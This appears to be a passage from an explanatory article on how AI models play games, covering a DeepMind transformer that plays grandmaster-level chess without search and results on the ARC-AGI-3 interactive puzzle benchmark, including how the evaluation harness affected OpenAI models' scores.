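The design of the neural network does not seem to be the obstacle. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on positions from ten million chess games and Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves. The network had 270 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and did not search ahead. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* reports that it still reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, though it could not converse. A general language model plays worse mainly because its developers trained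 it to do something else.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Chess is a poor test of whether a model can learn a new game, since the internet is full of chess. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of interactive puzzles designed to avoid this problem. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the aim, and has to work out both by experimenting, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The puzzles contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge of language helps very little.

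The foundation says that people can solve all of these games, but not that everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Many games had six or more successful players. An attempt typically lasted about seven minutes across all the games tested, including those the foundation rejected.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

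(h / a)²

with a limit slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 per cent. The leading models could hold a conversation and write software, but they scored below the roughly 6.7 per cent that a model would have earned by completing only the easy first level of every game as efficiently as a person.

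The models' failures had at least two causes. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored nothing on its own and 97.1 per cent with software that researchers at Duke University had written to help it use its history of moves. It could already see the grid and choose actions, but had managed the information poorly without the software. In another game, it scored nothing with or without the software. There it failed to work out what to do, and better record-keeping did not make up for that.

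OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed the poor results of the company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model reasons at length before each action, but the official harness did not pass that reasoning on to the next turn. With OpenAI's harness, the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. With this setup, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

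Letting a model keep its earlier reasoning during a game seems fair, since a person playing the same game remembers what she was just thinking. The ARC Prize Foundation uses a minimal harness to treat every company's model alike and to leave the choice of what to write down to the model. It now reports results both from this harness and from harnesses that keep the model's earlier reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best score as 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves the model's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, so TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that score with 99.9 per cent. The rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is the fair comparison, and it is still very large.

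The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the harness that preserved its earlier work, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it had to rely on its own visible notes, which used a compact code to record the positions of objects, the rules it had discovered and its planned actions.

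At its highest reasoning setting and with its reasoning preserved, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more experimentation than people even after they learned to solve the games. But the standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

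The high score does not show how far Astra's ability extends. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the test games private and made them different from the public examples, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But a company can generate large numbers of similar games for training, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a computer. For these reasons, the foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

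The gap at unfamiliar puzzles closed in about six months, at least with a favourable harness. None of the chess results above includes Astra, so they don't show whether it plays much better than o3 did. A language model that can run other programs doesn't need to play chess well, because it can use Stockfish to choose its moves.
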